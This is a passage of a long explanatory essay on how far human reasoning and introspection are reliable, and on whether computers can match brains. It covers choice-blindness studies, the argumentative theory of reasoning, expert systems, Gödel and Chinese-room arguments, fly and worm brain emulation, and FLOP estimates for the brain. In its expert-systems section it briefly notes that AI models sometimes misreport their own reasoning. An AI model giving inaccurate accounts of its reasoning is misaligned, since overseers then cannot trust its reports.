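Newell and Shanks (2014) argue in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that psychologists have greatly exaggerated the power of unconscious causes. They object that people in the stocking study may have looked at the stockings one pair at a time from left to right. Shoppers who did that, and who preferred the latest pair when they saw no difference, would choose the pair on the right. In that case the order of viewing caused the choice, and people who denied that position had influenced them were not exactly wrong. But none of the shoppers said they had taken the last pair because all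 the pairs seemed the same.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that researchers have confused a decision with its causes. Someone may be well aware of weighing up two pairs of stockings without knowing what made them choose one. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does little to help anyone who wants to copy the decision, because they need to know what caused it. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness weaken many of the studies, but reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence. They also think the brain's structure makes gaps likely between what people do and what they can report.

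### Choice blindness

The stocking study also can't show which shoppers gave a false reason, since some of them might have picked the pair on the right anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues solved this problem with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph.

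People noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened, and at most 26% even counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed. They did little better when the two faces looked very different. Some people who missed a swap gave reasons that could not have been their real ones, such as liking the dark hair of the woman in the photograph they were handed when they had chosen a blonde. A few gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as liking the woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph wasn't smiling. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations for faces people had chosen. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed but were too polite to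 say so.

So a confident and detailed explanation can easily be false, though it doesn't follow that most are. Outside a laboratory, the photograph in your hand is the one you picked, and what you like about it now is a decent guess at why you picked it. The stakes in the photograph experiment were also low, and few people have firm views about strangers' faces. But Hall and Johansson later used a trick survey to reverse people's answers to moral questions. Many people missed the change and argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

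In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater goes further, arguing that people who misreport their beliefs and motives have no true ones hidden somewhere deeper. He thinks people improvise their beliefs and preferences when they need them, and stay fairly consistent because they use their earlier improvisations as precedents. He worked with Johansson and Hall on a follow-up to the photograph experiment, and the results fit this idea well. When people saw a pair of faces again, they tended to choose the one they wrongly believed they had chosen before.

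Chater's theory explains shallow preferences better than deep ones. The trick probably would not work with photographs of someone's own children. Andrew Wiles spent seven years trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and he did not improvise the wish to prove it each day. Chater could reply that Wiles had thousands of precedents to follow. That may be right, but a preference that rests on thousands of precedents is hard to distinguish from one the brain has stored.

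The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that inventing reasons after the fact can be useful. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or custom, which often contain good information that nobody has put into words. Suppose a cook always washes his hands after touching raw chicken, only because his mother did. When his daughter asks why, he says that raw chicken can make you ill. That was never his reason, but it is true, and now that he believes it he can also keep the chicken away from the salad. This works only if the habit was a good one. If a gambler invents a reason for his useless habit of blowing on the dice, he ends up with a false belief.

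### Reasoning as a way to persuade

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber defend the best-known form of the bold version. They start from the fact that people are very good at finding support for what they already think and bad at looking for objections, which is a strange design for a tool meant to improve one's beliefs. In The New York Times' *Reason Seen More as Weapon Than Path to Truth* (2011), Mercier says reasoning "was a purely social phenomenon", which evolved to help people convince others and to be careful when others try to convince them.

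In *Collectivized Intellectualism*, Wald and Smith illustrate the theory with an imaginary pair of early humans. Jim has found a lot of food, but needs Sally's help to gather it. Sally doesn't know Jim well enough to take his word for it. If he can give her good reasons to believe him, she doesn't have to trust him, and both of them get to eat. Jim gains nothing by looking for reasons to doubt himself, so he is biased. Sally could waste a day or walk into danger if he is wrong, so she demands good reasons. Jim therefore has to offer fairly good arguments, even if he only wants to convince her.

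This view predicts that people judge an argument more strictly when it comes from someone else. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested that by getting people to judge their own arguments without knowing it. In the first experiment, 237 people solved five short logic problems online and explained their answers. In a typical problem of this kind, none of the apples in a shop is organic, and the solver has to work out what follows about the fruit there. (Some of the fruit is not organic.) Everyone then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another person. For one problem, the argument was really the participant's own, and the website showed a different answer as the one the participant had given.

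About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the trick. Of those who hadn't, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their bad arguments but only 41% of their good ones, so they were not just being contrary. In a second experiment, 174 people first gave a quick answer and then wrote an argument for it. Writing the argument changed few minds, and people were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%). When they later saw their own arguments presented as someone else's, those who missed the trick rejected bad arguments much more often than good ones, as in the first experiment.

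A Discover article with the same title, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, points out that the main results leave out the people who noticed the trick, who tended to be better at the problems. The rest may not have been paying much attention. Another problem with the comparison is that people who had originally been wrong now saw the right answer presented as their own. Some may have kept it because it looked right, without finding any flaw in the argument against it. The experiments are good evidence that people barely check their own arguments, but weaker evidence that they are skilled at checking other people's.

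### Groups and the card task

A puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason provides better evidence that people can judge arguments. Four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they have to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number.

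In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this puzzle to 32 students who worked alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals got it right, but 75% of the groups did. Voting can't explain the difference, because if each of five people has a 9% chance of being right, a majority will be right less than 1% of the time. Even if anyone who had the right answer always convinced the others, a group of five would succeed only 38% of the time, since all five would be wrong 62% of the time (0.91⁵). The real groups did about twice as well, so some of them must have found an answer during the discussion that none of their members would have found alone. Later experiments found somewhat smaller gains, but groups still did much better than individuals.

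In experiments by Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, many people switched to the right answer after they read a good argument for it, with no confident person present. This is evidence that the group did not simply follow its most confident member. Mercier and Sperber (2019) note that a mathematical proof from a scoundrel should convince a competent audience as well as one from an honest person. When they and their colleagues gave people equally strong arguments from trusted and distrusted sources, the source did not seem to affect how people judged the arguments.

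The card task supports Mercier and Sperber's claim that reasoning works best in groups, but it fits poorly with the idea that reasoning only justifies choices already made, because some groups found an answer that none of their members had before the discussion.

### What reasoning evolved for

Wald and Smith accept nearly all the evidence about bias but explain it differently. They think reasoning evolved to give people better beliefs, and to do so in groups. They compare it to hunting by wolves, which hunt to feed themselves but can catch much larger prey in a pack. Similarly, if each person makes the best case for their own opinion, the group hears the best case for several opinions and nobody has to work them all out. Other people also catch mistakes, which matters because a small error early in a long argument can ruin everything that follows.

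Both theories predict that individuals will be biased and groups will succeed, so experiments on people today can hardly distinguish them. Wald and Smith appeal instead to prehistory, arguing that early humans would rarely have had to persuade someone who didn't trust them, but would often have had problems to solve together. That is plausible, since people who live in small bands mostly deal with people they know, but there is little direct evidence of how people talked to each other 150,000 years ago.

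The psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote *Kluge*, has a less flattering explanation. The New York Times reports that he thinks biases are accidents of how memory works, because people remember familiar things best and their own beliefs are very familiar. If so, bias has no purpose. *My presentation on Mercier and Sperber's Argumentative Theory* (2012), a post with discussion on the blog Evolving Thoughts, objects that biological traits rarely have one main function, and that other species reason in order to keep track of the world. Mercier and Sperber can answer the point about animals, because they use "reasoning" narrowly, for thinking about reasons as reasons, which a crow doesn't have to do to work out how to reach food.

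### Where good choices come from

If reasoning mostly justifies choices, something else must make them, and many of those choices are good. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed a fire lieutenant who had suddenly ordered his crew out of a burning house shortly before the floor they had been standing on collapsed into a burning basement. The lieutenant attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Klein questioned him and found a better explanation. The fire had not responded to water as it should, and the room was too hot for such a quiet fire. The lieutenant had noticed that something didn't fit, although he couldn't say what.

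His explanation was badly wrong, but his decision was excellent. His brain had somehow compared what he sensed with years of experience of fires, which is the kind of work the answer-finding view describes. Monkeys also add up evidence about moving dots without explaining their choices. So the rationalising view is compatible with the answer-finding view. Mercier and Sperber think that most beliefs come from unconscious inference and that reasons come later. On their account, the brain finds answers, but people have little access to how it does so.

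In *Our brains evolved to survive, not to find truth*, McKee makes the broader claim that evolution favoured social cohesion over accuracy. This may well explain some shared myths, but it can't be true of everything the brain does, because even an animal with strong social bonds must judge the distance to a cliff edge accurately to survive.

Conscious reasoning also finds some answers. To work out 17 times 24, people can multiply 17 by 20 and by 4, then add the results to get 408, without first guessing the answer. Mercier and Sperber can accept this, because a trait can be useful for things it didn't evolve for, as hands are for playing the piano. Their theory about how reasoning began therefore doesn't limit what reasoning can do now, in people or in machines.

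### The trouble with asking experts

In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers built programs called expert systems from experts' accounts of their own thinking. They interviewed doctors, geologists and engineers, and turned the answers into rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms and this test result, then suspect this infection". If experts often misreport how they think, these programs should have worked badly.

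Some programs built from experts' explanations worked well. MYCIN, a Stanford program with several hundred rules, recommended drugs for serious infections. In a 1979 test, specialists judged 65% of its recommendations acceptable, a slightly higher share than for any of the five Stanford experts given the same cases. So experts' explanations can contain a lot of useful knowledge, at least in a narrow field with textbooks and laboratory tests.

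But getting the rules out of people was very slow. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this research, called it a bottleneck. He described experts who would agree to a rule and then add that, once you had seen enough patients, you realised it wasn't true. The rules turned into an ever-longer list of special cases.

In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared the two ways of getting rules for a program that diagnoses soybean diseases. They wrote one set of rules with the help of a plant pathologist, and a learning program worked out the other from a few hundred examples of diseased plants with their diagnoses. On new plants, the expert's rules put the correct disease first about 72% of the time, and the learned rules about 98%. People had diagnosed the example plants, so they could recognise these diseases much better than they could explain how.

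This is only one task, and some of the expert's knowledge may have been lost when it was turned into rules. It also doesn't show that the expert confabulated, because the expert may only have left things out. As the psychologist Darcia Narvaez told The New York Times in a criticism of Mercier and Sperber, much of what people know can't be put into words. An AI developer can address both omission and confabulation by learning from what experts do as well as from what they say. But a system that learns from examples may be no better than the fire lieutenant at explaining itself, and today's AI models sometimes misreport their own reasoning.

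### How biased people produce science

Science can reach the right answer even if individual reasoning is as biased as Mercier and Sperber think. Scientists are not much of an exception to that bias. Joseph Priestley, one of the best experimenters in chemistry, isolated oxygen in 1774 and interpreted it using the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. He defended that theory until he died thirty years later. Antoine Lavoisier, who had good reason to want Priestley to be wrong, used the same gas to show that burning things combine with oxygen, and other chemists came to accept his explanation.

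In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier studied how the surprising right answer to a reasoning problem spreads through large groups. It spread when people could discuss the problem, but little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. The researchers suggest that scientific theories, which are often very hard to believe at first, may spread partly because people can argue for them.

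So an AI system might not need a single reasoner that is fair to every side. Developers could have one program propose answers and another check them for mistakes, and accept only the answers that pass. This approach is promising because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, as the card task shows.

Criticism doesn't always work. Almost anyone can see why the 7 matters once somebody explains it, but few political arguments end that way. Wald and Smith cite the legal scholar Dan Kahan's finding that American conservatives with better reasoning skills were *more* likely to deny that people are changing the climate, perhaps because they were better at defending what they already thought. Criticism also depends on critics who make different mistakes. Wald and Smith note that two separate systems are unlikely to go wrong in exactly the same way, which is why engineers sometimes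 have independent computers repeat a calculation. A hundred copies of one AI model are not independent in this sense and could all miss the same error.

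## The view that computation cannot reproduce what brains do

Some philosophers and physicists think that no program, however well written or trained, could do everything a brain does. Some of them expect any program to behave less intelligently than a person, while the philosopher John Searle argued only that it would not understand anything.

### Planets that solve no equations

The soap-bubble argument that Topper drew from Dreyfus goes back to a remark about planets in *What Computers Still Can't Do*. People can tell how the ground slopes from the way cobblestones look smaller and closer together in the distance. Dreyfus wrote that saying the brain must go through a series of operations to do this is as absurd as saying planets must solve differential equations to stay in orbit. If brains are like planets, then, as with the bubble, their existence doesn't show how hard intelligence is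 to compute.

The same sentence in Dreyfus also mentions a slide rule, which finds square roots without the steps a digital computer takes. Topper (2023), in *Is the Human Brain a Computer?*, points out that a slide rule still computes in its own way, so a brain that resembles one computes too.

Topper gave up the argument after realising he had overlooked the time that natural processes take. The Earth takes a year to go round the sun, while a computer can calculate the whole orbit in a fraction of a second. Natural processes also use energy. A soap film, for example, has to do physical work to reach its final shape.

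Soap films don't always find the best shape, a point Topper takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If you put pins between two sheets of glass and dip them in soapy water, the film joins the pins with a short network of lines. For four pins at the corners of a rectangle 3 centimetres by 4, the shortest network is about 9.2 centimetres long, but the film can also settle into one of 9.9 centimetres and stay there. With many pins, finding the shortest network is extremely hard for computers, and soap films do it poorly.

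Topper asks whether nature can do anything that a computer can't do with similar time and energy. The worst case would be an exponential slowdown, in which each part added to a system doubles the work of simulating it, so that fifty more parts would multiply the work by about a million billion. According to Topper, the only known examples are certain quantum computations, and there is no good evidence that brains perform any. Quantum computers need heavy shielding from their surroundings, and brains have none. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states needed for such computations would break down in a brain within about a ten-trillionth of a second, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire.

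This is a good reason not to expect an exponential slowdown, but a much milder one could still make the project hopeless. Even if the work of simulating a brain atom by atom grew only in proportion to the number of atoms, there would be far too many atoms to simulate. Topper relies on estimates for a coarser simulation, so a more limited version of Dreyfus's argument still holds, which is that we can't infer from the brain how much computing is enough until somebody shows what a simulation can leave out.

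Dreyfus also had a more practical objection to the AI of his day. The more a person knows about a subject, the more easily they remember other things about it, but a database of facts gets slower to search as it grows. Topper thinks Dreyfus was right about this, and researchers have largely abandoned such databases as a route to general intelligence. But a neural network of a fixed size takes about as long to answer no matter how much it has learned, so the objection doesn't apply to programs in general.

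### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas in 1961, and Penrose in 1989, tried to show that minds are not programs by using a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take any set of rules for proving statements about whole numbers that covers ordinary arithmetic and that a computer could apply. Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers, usually called G, that in effect says "these rules never prove G". Then:

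1. If the rules proved G, G would be false, so the rules would have proved something false.
2. So if the rules prove only truths, they never prove G.
3. That is what G says, so G is true.

A machine that follows the rules can never prove G, but Lucas could see that G was true, so he concluded that he was not that machine. Since the same reasoning works against any other machine, he concluded that he was not a machine at all. Dreyfus explicitly rejected the argument, although he would have liked its conclusion.

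The problem is the "if" in line 2, because Lucas can know that G is true only if he knows that the rules never prove anything false. A machine can also work out that G is true *if* the rules are sound, and computers have checked proofs of Gödel's theorem since the 1980s. For a few simple axioms, it may be obvious that the rules are sound. But if Lucas's brain runs a program, that program is enormously long, and Lucas can't read it, let alone check it for contradictions. Even experts can be wrong about short lists of axioms. The logician Gottlob Frege built a system on axioms he thought were sound, and Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction.

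Turing had answered this argument before Lucas made it, in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and added that the theorems do not determine how much intelligence a machine might show if it is not claimed to be infallible. Mathematicians guess, make mistakes and correct them. A machine that does the same can decide that G is true, at the risk of being wrong about some statements of this kind.

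The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, and that is not a good reason to think that everyone else is cleverer than he is.

Penrose thinks brains exploit quantum processes, but these would also have to be new to physics, because an ordinary quantum computer can compute only what a Turing machine can, though it is much faster at some tasks. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggest that these processes happen in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. That could be true, but the argument from Gödel gives little reason to expect it.

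### Simulated storms and simulated minds

Searle used a thought experiment to argue that no program understands anything merely by running. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes listed as the response, and passes them back. The rules are good enough that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argued that a computer only follows rules like these.

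One reply is to put the program in a robot, so that it can see the things the words refer to. Searle answered that a camera would only bring more symbols into the room. He also thought that people confuse simulating a thing with making one. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) quotes his remark that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to "leave us all drenched".

A simulation can reproduce some processes but not others. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated calculator gives real answers and a simulated chess player can beat you. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that copying a process closely can produce the real thing when the process consists of processing information, as he thinks cognition does. If thinking is instead more like raining, a simulation of it would not think.

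Whether a program understands anything hardly matters for its behaviour. Searle's Chinese room story supposes from the start that the rulebook gives excellent answers, so it can't show that a program would give bad ones. A bridge designed by a program that understands nothing can still stand up. Whether the room understands is harder to settle because the word is ambiguous. The room can translate a joke and explain why it is funny, which is understanding in one sense. It may well lack the experience of getting the joke, but if "understanding" means that experience, the argument is about consciousness.

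Bishop and Nasuto's November 2026 paper is also about consciousness. They argue that consciousness depends on metabolism, the chemistry that keeps a living thing going, and on how living matter organises itself. They think computation can't replace these processes because they agree with Searle that computation depends on an observer. They leave open whether some other kind of artificial device could be conscious. They also suggest that consciousness could have effects of its own. If it does, a machine without it might be worse at some tasks, but a critic would need to say which ones.

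### Brains as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith deny that machines will even *behave* with general intelligence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (9 October 2026), they defend their earlier book's claim that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They are strict materialists and don't say that the brain does anything non-physical. They argue that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that mathematics can't provide a good enough model of a brain.

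Landgrebe and Smith call brains complex systems, which exchange energy with their surroundings, behave differently in different contexts and never settle into a fixed range of possible states. Their main technical claim is that these systems are not *ergodic*. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history is the same as the average over many separate cases. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Suppose you repeatedly bet all your money on a coin toss. Heads multiplies your money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so the bet looks good. If many people start with $100 each and play 100 rounds, they will have about $13,000 each on average, but a few extremely lucky players will hold nearly all the money. Someone who gets 50 heads and 50 tails ends up with 52 cents.

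Machine learning reduces a program's average error on past examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if the world is not ergodic, future cases won't be like past ones, so good results in training don't guarantee good results on new cases. They are right that there is no guarantee, but the gamble they use as an example is easy to model. A program can calculate that a player should bet only a quarter of their money each round, which makes a typical player's money grow by about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith accept that their example is simple, and say that real complex systems lack such regularity. But if the world had no lasting patterns at all, brains couldn't learn from experience either.

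Landgrebe and Smith also discuss a modern form of the argument from the brain. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer, which would have to be a quantum computer, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, this computer can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture about physics.

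They also reply that the principle is useful only to someone who already has the right equations and the starting state. For a brain, the starting state would be the quantum state of roughly 100 trillion trillion interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody will ever measure. This is a strong objection to copying a particular brain atom by atom, but few people hope to build AI that way.

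Landgrebe and Smith's last reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a model that predicts an open environment, because it would only reproduce one possible history of that brain. But a living person also has only one history, and nobody can predict an open environment very well. If a simulated physicist did physics as well as the original, it would be what Landgrebe and Smith call impossible. They say that the human brain can respond well to unpredictable events without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. So brains do this without a complete mathematical model of the world, and Landgrebe and Smith don't explain why a machine would need one.

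Landgrebe and Smith's argument about neural networks is stronger. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs, but Landgrebe and Smith point out that the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network. They also criticise AI benchmarks, but accept that faulty tests don't prove their thesis.

Rapaport was criticizing the book, but most of his criticism also applies to the new paper. He distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully from the claim that nobody ever could. Turing proved something of the second kind when he showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport says Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof. They support the second claim with evidence for the first and with the opinions of the physicists Richard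 Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport suggests that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have been just as pessimistic about the mathematics that calculus later made possible.

The October paper clarifies Rapaport's point. In it, Landgrebe and Smith say they claim only that people can't get a complex system's equations, not that the system would be uncomputable if people knew them. They doubt that the human mind can create the necessary mathematics, even with computers' help. This is a prediction about what mathematicians will achieve, not a theorem, though it could be right.

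Rapaport also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith ask for too much. They write that self-driving cars need the reliability of mathematical proof, which no human driver has. People's intelligence varies, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. A partial model may even be better than a complete one, because an animal that sensed everything around it would be too overwhelmed to act. None of this shows that any particular imperfect model is good enough, and somebody has to build one to find out.

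### The artificial ear

In January 2011, the writer Timothy Lee and the economist Robin Hanson argued on their blogs about whether people could copy a brain in software. Hanson's post *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on Overcoming Bias, quotes Lee's objection at length. Lee said that one computer can imitate another because the second computer's designers wrote down which details matter. Nobody designed the brain, he argued, so anyone copying it would have to guess which details matter, and small mistakes would grow into large ones, as they do in weather forecasts.

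Hanson answered that brains, unlike the weather, evolved to process signals. A device that processes signals has to protect them from everything else going on inside it. A radio that changed station whenever it warmed up would be useless. So most of what happens in a brain should make little difference to its signals, and a copy can ignore it. As evidence, he cited the about 200,000 people who already had artificial ears, which don't simulate the ear's tissue in detail. He added that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of drugs.

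A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone, and a processor splits it into about twenty bands of pitch. Electrodes then stimulate the auditory nerve, which in a healthy ear receives signals from thousands of sensory cells. Many users can talk on the telephone, though music and noisy rooms are difficult. So a crude copy of the right signals can restore much of a person's hearing. But scientists already knew what signals the ear sends, and a living brain spends months learning to interpret the new ones. If engineers replaced the whole brain, no living brain would be left to compensate for their mistakes, so the artificial parts would have to learn too.

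Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, further objected that knowing a system's parts in detail doesn't always let you predict what the whole will do. For example, biologists knew the chemistry of proteins well but couldn't in general calculate their folded shapes. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Lee was right that simulating every detail was impractical, but AlphaFold didn't simulate the folding. It learned from proteins whose shapes people already knew.

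Hanson later told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers only need to understand how each type of brain cell processes signals, not why that processing produces a mind. Researchers have begun to test this idea on animals.

### Worms, flies and mice

The best evidence for Hanson comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the report, and others built from the map. Incoming pulses raise or lower a model neuron's voltage, which leaks away over time, and the neuron fires if the voltage gets high enough. Each connection's strength is its number of synapses on the map multiplied by a constant that is the same for the whole brain.

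Shiu and colleagues set that number using one well-studied response, in which neurons that taste sugar make the fly extend its feeding tube. They then used the model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and what would happen if experimenters switched some of them on or off. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct, which is impressive for a model that leaves out almost all of the biology. But both behaviours are simple and unusually well understood. The model's neurons also stay silent until something stimulates them, and it omits most of the effects of the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

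The worm *C. elegans* is still hard to model, even though its wiring diagram is complete. One reason is that many of its signals don't travel through the connections in the diagram. Researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs, and the signals often differed from predictions based on the diagram. Some signals travel as chemicals released outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides, an important group of these chemicals.

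The most complete worm model they describe, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons and a body with 96 muscles. All it can do is zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Another group ignored the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

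On the other hand, two worms of the same age can differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections, and both still show typical worm behavior. So a copy of a nervous system may not need to get every connection right, although other differences between the worms might compensate for the mismatched connections.

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. Models cover only small parts. One simulates about 230,000 neurons in the region that handles vision, 52,000 of them in detail. Independent experiments confirmed some of its predictions about wiring, but the simulated electrical activity didn't match later recordings until researchers adjusted the connections. Another model, a neural network that uses no wiring diagram, was trained on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films and can predict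 how neurons will respond to films it hasn't seen.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. These failures don't suggest that neurons do something no program could do, but they give some support to Landgrebe and Smith, who expected people to have trouble getting the models. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a living mouse is physically infeasible for now, so researchers will have to learn to infer what neurons do from their structure.

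In 2026 several groups connected models of fly brains to simulated bodies. In March, Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walks and grooms itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that this fly can't form memories because its connections never change. The article also gives it 91% accuracy, but that appears to be the score of Shiu's earlier model. In September, researchers published the first complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and people online were soon using it to play video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), says that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that most of the demonstrations he could check don't run all the way from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one song and hardly used what it saw.

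A model from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia provides better evidence than realistic walking alone, because it also matches what happens inside the animal. In *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a Chinese news report on a neuroscience conference in November, 许 (2026) says that researchers connected a fly's nerve cord to all 96 of its leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, the neurons that carry commands down from the brain became active in a pattern like that of live flies. Switching on those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn.

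Realistic walking is easy to produce. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a virtual animal with the wiring of a worm and the body of a fly. An artificial neural network, trained by trial and error, translates the worm's signals into movements of the fly's legs. The animal walks much like a fly, though no such creature could exist and the model reveals nothing about either species. Tuthill and colleagues mean this as a warning to biologists who want to know how real flies walk, but it is more encouraging for engineers, who may only want something that can walk.

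## How much computing power the brain shows to be enough

A very simple model of a fly's brain can predict much of how the fly feeds. If an equally simple model of a human brain would be intelligent, we can estimate how powerful a computer would be enough from roughly how many parts the brain has and how often they signal. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of such estimates by AI Impacts, gives a range from 10<sup>12</sup> (a trillion) to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP/s. A good phone can reach the lowest figure, but all the world's computers together fall far short of the highest.

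### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and about a million nerve fibres connect it to the rest of the brain. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the scene, for example whether it contains an edge or something moving. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the retina to rate the whole brain:

1. The retina makes about a million of these detections ten times a second, or 10 million a second.
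2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second relied on efficient programs that do the work of thousands of neurons at once, as the vision programs seemed to do for the retina. Divided among 100 billion neurons, that rate leaves 1,000 instructions a second for each, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one.

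Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured the fraction Kasparov could apply, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

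Moravec predicted that computers this powerful would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, and he was nearly right. In 2022 a video-game graphics card that cost less than $2,000 could perform almost 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s.

### Counting the brain's signals

The most thorough estimate came from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and tried four methods. Carlsmith most trusts the method of counting the signals that pass between cells. Like Hanson, Carlsmith reasons that a model that gets these signals right can leave out the rest of what happens in a cell.

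Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the work, gives the figures. A brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and an average neuron probably fires between once a second and once every ten seconds. Each time a pulse reaches a synapse, the model has to work out its effect on the next neuron. That could take a single FLOP, which is enough to add the synapse's strength to a running total, or as many as 100 if real synapses are more complicated:

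- low estimate: 10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 0.1 pulses a second × 1 FLOP = 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s
- high estimate: 10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 1 pulse a second × 100 FLOP = 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which comes to the same range for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons.

The range leaves out chemicals that spread between cells, and it may not allow enough computation for learning. Carlsmith doubts that these would add much. The chemical signals could matter a great deal to behaviour and still take little computation to model, because a slow chemical that affects a whole region needs few updates. Shiu's fly model supports the low end of the range, since it gives each connection a single strength and still predicts a lot. But the worm's wiring diagram misses many of its signals, which is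 a reason for caution.

The range would be far too low if single neurons do much more than these models assume. Carlsmith mentions a large artificial network that other researchers built to imitate one neuron in detail. If each neuron required that much computation, a brain would need about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modeling each one may be wasteful. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one.

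### Vision, energy and communication

Carlsmith also tried Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, and found that Moravec had underestimated what the retina does. Besides detecting edges and motion, it can, for example, anticipate where a moving object is going and signal that something expected has failed to appear. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output well seem to need at least 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from there gives an estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight, because the networks may use far more computation than necessary.

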